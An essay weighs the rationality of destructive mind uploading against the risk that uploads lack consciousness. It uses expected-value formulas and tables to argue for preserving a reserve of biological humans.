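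Agar illustrates this with a bet offered by an all-knowing being. You win a small sum of money if your main philosophical beliefs are true, and you die if they are false. He is fairly sure that physicalism is true, but he wouldn't take the bet. Few people would, but the small prize makes it easy to refuse. Someone who wouldn't accept a 1 percent chance of death for $100 might accept it for several extra centuries of life.

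Levy also argues that uploading is less likely to cause death than Agar recognizes, but experts disagree widely about this. Schneider said in Nautilus' *Would you have any cosmetic neurology done?* that uploading would be suicide, because the upload wouldn't be conscious and wouldn't be you. *AI and Consciousness* lists Seth, Godfrey-Smith, Block, Searle, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell among those who think that conscious AI is at best a distant prospect. With so many informed sceptics, it would be hard to justify putting the probability of death close to zero. But their doubts differ. Godfrey-Smith, for example, would accept an artificial brain with the right physical rhythms, so his doubts apply to only some kinds of upload.

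Several theories of consciousness give specific reasons to doubt that uploads would be conscious, while no comparable theory implies that a person loses consciousness by keeping her brain. A commenter in an online discussion of Agar's paper objects that one could also invent a risk for people who don't upload, such as some undetectable annihilation. This would be a good reply if the doubt about uploads were just as arbitrary.

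Levy's other objection is that Agar measures the losses from uploading by the standards of the people who will be able to upload, but the gains by ours. The IEET summary gives his example of a choice between £1 million for certain and a 1 percent chance of £150 million. Most people would take the million, but someone already very rich might prefer the gamble. The people who can upload may be in a similar position, already having long lives and enhanced minds, so they may care more about the further gains than we do.

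Levy is right that Agar should use the same standards for both. But his rich gambler keeps the old fortune if the bet fails, while someone who uploads destructively risks what she already has. Having more to lose could make her more cautious.

### How good an uploaded life would have to be

Let *p* be the chance that the upload has no experience, *U* the value of a successful uploaded life and *V* the value of staying biological. If an unconscious upload is worth nothing to the person, uploading has an expected value of (1 – *p*)*U*. It is the better bet only when

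$$(1-p)U>V,\quad\text{or}\quad U>\frac{V}{1-p}$$

| Chance that the upload has no experience | How good a successful uploaded life must be |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than 1.01 times *V* |
| 5% | More than 1.05 times *V* |
| 20% | More than 1.25 times *V* |
| 50% | More than 2 times *V* |
| 90% | More than 10 times *V* |

These figures assume that the upload would be the same person. If she cares only about her own future and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a conscious upload would be someone else, the required value doubles, from 1.25*V* to 2.5*V* at *p* = 20 percent.

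Gustafsson and Kosonen's *Prudential Longtermism* gives figures that help convert this into years. A 30-year-old American in 2019 could expect to live another 50 years. At *p* = 20 percent, an upload would need more than 62.5 equally good years to be worth the risk. If medicine stopped ageing and her yearly risk of death stayed at 0.13 percent, she could expect about 770 more years, and the upload would need more than 960.

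An upload with good backups might last much longer than that. So at 20 percent, Agar needs to show that the best uploaded life would be at most a quarter better than an enhanced biological one. His point about lotteries helps his case only a little. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, for instance, the upload would have to live about 1.56 times as long instead of 1.25 times.

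Gustafsson and Kosonen think that *U* could be enormous, since technicians could make many copies of an upload. They argue that if your relation to each copy is the one that matters in survival, the good years of all the copies add up for you. Two uploads that live for three years each would then be better for you than one that lives for four. With a thousand copies, each with a life as good as your biological one, *U* would be 1,000*V*, and destructive uploading would be worth doing even with a 99.8 percent chance of failure, which seems hard to accept. They acknowledge the worry that, on such reasoning, a very unlikely but enormous benefit outweighs everything else.

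Their mathematics also gives Agar some support. Suppose you care about your future self in proportion to how much of your present psychology survives. If a fraction *w* survives each year, and each year of life has a value of *u*, then an upload that never dies is worth

$$uw+uw^2+uw^3+\cdots=\frac{uw}{1-w}$$

At *w* = 99 percent, this comes to 99 years' worth of value, even though the upload lives forever. With the same discount, a biological life without ageing and with a 0.13 percent risk of death each year is worth about 88 years. The single immortal upload is then only 13 percent better, so uploading is worth the risk only if *p* is below about 11.5 percent. For someone who discounts the future this way, Agar's 20 percent is enough to justify keeping a biological body.

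### Dying patients and uploads that suffer

A patient with six months to live has much less to lose. At *p* = 20 percent, uploading needs to give her only seven and a half good months. Even at 99 percent, 50 good years would be enough. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for some terminally ill people, but he expects such cases to be rare if life extension comes first. Even if he is right, uploading could still be rational for a patient whose disease is incurable when the technology becomes available.

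Her biological prospects may be better than six months. If there is a 10 percent chance that a new treatment will give her 40 years, *V* is about 4.5 years, and at *p* = 20 percent the upload must offer more than 5.6 years. She could also live out her remaining months and then have her brain preserved for scanning. She would lose none of *V*, but the emulation might be worse. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* describes how freezing can fracture tissue and form ice crystals that disrupt the connections between cells, which a scanner would need to record.

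The formula also assumes that the worst outcome is having no experience. An upload that suffered could be worse off than that. Let *s* be the chance that the upload is conscious but has a terrible life, and *S* how bad that life would be. Uploading is then better only when

$$(1-p-s)U-sS>V$$

Suppose *p* is 20 percent and *s* is 5 percent. If the terrible life is as bad as the successful one is good, *U* must exceed 1.43*V*. If it is ten times as bad, *U* must exceed 4*V*. If it is fifteen times as bad or worse, no value of *U* makes uploading worthwhile, even for a patient who would otherwise die the same day.

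An agreement to switch off any upload that requested it would limit *S* in most cases. It wouldn't help the cook whose pleasure and pain have been swapped, because she never complains about her dinners and nobody would know to ask.

### A mistake that everyone shares

Suppose a thousand people upload and each has a 20 percent chance of losing all experience. If the failures are independent, as they might be if surgeons occasionally made mistakes, about 200 people lose their experience and about 800 keep it. But if the 20 percent is the chance that silicon can't support experience, either everyone keeps their experience or everyone loses it. The expected loss is 200 people in both cases, and each person's risk is the same. Someone who considers only her own prospects therefore has no reason to care whether the risk is shared.

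A society does have a reason to care, because a shared failure could leave nobody who feels anything. *P-Zombie Universe* calls it an existential catastrophe if digital people without morally relevant experience fill the galaxy and nobody knows they lack it. Keeping some people biological would prevent a total loss. The table assumes a 20 percent chance of shared failure and counts a biological life as 1 and a successful uploaded life as 2.

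| Share of people who upload | Average value per person if uploads are conscious | If they aren't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.54 |
| Everyone | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |

Converting everyone has the highest expected value, so on these numbers, a person who considers only the total expected welfare of people alive now has no reason to keep anyone biological. Someone who thinks losing everyone is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of humanity might well accept an expected value of 1.54 instead of 1.6.

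There is also a reason that doesn't require any special aversion to risk. Biological people can have children. If uploads turned out to be unconscious, a surviving tenth of humanity could eventually rebuild a full-sized population, whereas a society with no living humans might have nobody to start from. Let *k* be the share of people who stay biological, and let *R* be the value they would save if uploads failed, including any future generations they made possible. Keeping them biological raises the expected total when

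$$pR>(1-p)k(U-V)$$

The left side is the expected benefit if uploads fail, and the right side is the expected loss to those who don't upload. With *p* at 20 percent and *k* at 10 percent, *R* must be more than 0.4, on a scale where 1 is the value of keeping everyone biological. With *k* at 1 percent, *R* need only be more than 0.04. A small group that could recover is therefore much easier to justify than a large one.

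Recovery would require land and resources, though. If nobody discovered that the uploads were unconscious, the uploads might keep using almost all of them, and biological humans would remain a tiny minority. Setting aside resources for biological humans in advance would make *R* larger even if nobody made that discovery.

Some people would probably stay biological without any encouragement, since many philosophers think that uploading is death. But their number could shrink as uploaded friends assured them that nothing had changed. A society that wanted a reserve of biological people would need to make biological life attractive enough for people to keep choosing it.

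### A safeguard for each doubt

Living humans protect against every way in which uploads could fail, but some failures have cheaper remedies.

| Doubt | Who would fail together | What would protect against it | What could reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience requires living tissue | All uploads | Living humans | A better theory of consciousness |
| The hardware is unsuitable | All uploads on that kind of machine | Other hardware, or living bodies until the question is settled | A better theory and analysis of the machines |
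| The emulation is poor | People copied by the same faulty method | Preserved originals and staged conversion | Brain research and testing |
| The upload is someone else | People uploaded by the same route | Nondestructive methods | Philosophical argument |

Poor emulation is the easiest problem to test for, at least when it affects what people say or do. If a new method causes noticeable faults in one patient in five, the chance that none of the first ten patients will have one is 11 percent, and the chance that none of the first twenty will is about 1 percent. Converting people in small groups would therefore reveal the problem before it affected many of them.

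Staged conversion is safer still if surgeons can reverse it. Agar imagines removing the parts of a brain that do arithmetic, preserving them perfectly and installing an implant in their place. If the implant failed, the surgeons could put the living tissue back. Destructive scanning can't be reversed this way because it slices up the tissue.

Doubts about hardware are harder to settle, but a mistake might be correctable. If conventional computers turned out to be unsuitable, technicians could move the stored emulations to better machines. The uploads would have missed some years of experience but might still have experiences later. Some hardware might not be digital, and *Does digital or “traditional” sentience dominate in expectation?* points out that discussions of future minds often overlook minds that are artificial but not digital.

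Using several kinds of hardware would also limit how many uploads a single mistake could leave without consciousness. If half of all uploads ran on machines with a separate device for each neuron, that half might be conscious even if integrated information theory were true. In case consciousness requires living tissue, Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest *biological uploading*, in which technicians would scan a person and use the scan to build a new living human with the same psychology. If conversion proved to be a mistake, stored scans might also be used to make living people again. But somebody would have to decide that this was needed, and the uploads would keep saying that they were conscious.

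Their reports couldn't settle the matter, for the same reasons that Joe's couldn't. They also couldn't show whether an upload is the original person, since the upload would have her memories either way.

Nondestructive scanning avoids the risk of death from a mistake about identity, because the original person goes on living. But if she hoped to become the upload, keeping her body alive may prevent that. *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?* (Brown 2024) defends the closest-continuer theory, and on that theory the upload presumably isn't her while her body is alive.

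Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that copies made from a scan don't continue the life of the person who lives on after it. If a woman is scanned at 40 and dies at 80, her 40-year-old self may survive as an upload, but the upload won't remember the four decades in between. Regular scans would shorten this gap.

How long someone should wait to upload depends on which doubt worries her. Suppose she has stopped ageing, has a 0.13 percent chance of dying each year, and expects 30 years of research to reduce the risk of a failed upload from 20 percent to 10 percent. Her chance of surviving the wait is about 96 percent, so her chance of surviving and then uploading successfully is about 87 percent, compared with 80 percent if she uploads today. She also gets 30 more biological years. If her remaining doubt is about living tissue and the research doesn't address it, waiting only adds a risk of dying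 first. She would then have to decide whether the uploaded life is worth the risk at all.

### The costs of staying biological

Bodies impose limits that uploads might escape. Chalmers describes limits on speed and capacity, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out limits on how long we can live, how much joy we can feel and how much we can benefit from extra resources.

Bodies also die in accidents and from disease. Even if medicine stopped ageing everywhere, a yearly death rate of 0.13 percent among eight billion people would mean about ten million deaths a year. If uploading could prevent most of these deaths, delaying it for a decade to study the remaining doubts would lead to up to a hundred million more deaths. This is a serious reason not to keep everyone biological until every doubt is resolved, especially since some may never be resolved.

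The disadvantages of biological bodies are even larger in space. *Digital minds are most of what matters* argues that biological populations would need stable habitats, and probably whole planets made suitable for them, while digital minds could run on computers built from local resources. It cites an estimate that there could be about 10⁵⁸ digital minds. Even with a 99 percent chance that they would be unconscious, the expected benefit would be enormous, so someone might conclude that the doubt is too small to matter.

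That would be a reason to create digital minds, but not to convert the last biological humans. If living people used a thousandth of the available resources, keeping them would reduce what the digital minds could gain by at most about a thousandth. With *p* at only 1 percent and successful uploads twice as well off as humans, keeping one person in a thousand biological would raise the expected total if it could save about a tenth of the value of a fully biological future.

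Experts on consciousness take seriously the possibility that experience requires biology, which distinguishes it from a threat that someone has just made up. This distinction helps answer the objection that the same reasoning would justify precautions against any imaginable disaster. *Big bang, low bar*, a discussion of AI risk, considers a similar objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities count, a large enough threat could forbid almost anything. It recommends relying on the judgment of relevant experts, even when their probabilities are imprecise and disputed. The reserve also requires few resources and leaves everyone else free to upload.

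The political risk is the hardest to estimate. Agar doubts that biological humans could live safely beside uploads whose intelligence kept growing. The transhumanist James Hughes thinks that democratic societies could protect the rights of both. Agar thinks this might work while the differences were moderate and stable, but not if one side's power grew exponentially. His worry applies to every plan that keeps the original humans alive. If the uploads later wanted the land or energy that biological humans used, a promise to leave those humans alone might not be enough. The humans would need some lasting control over the resources they depended on.
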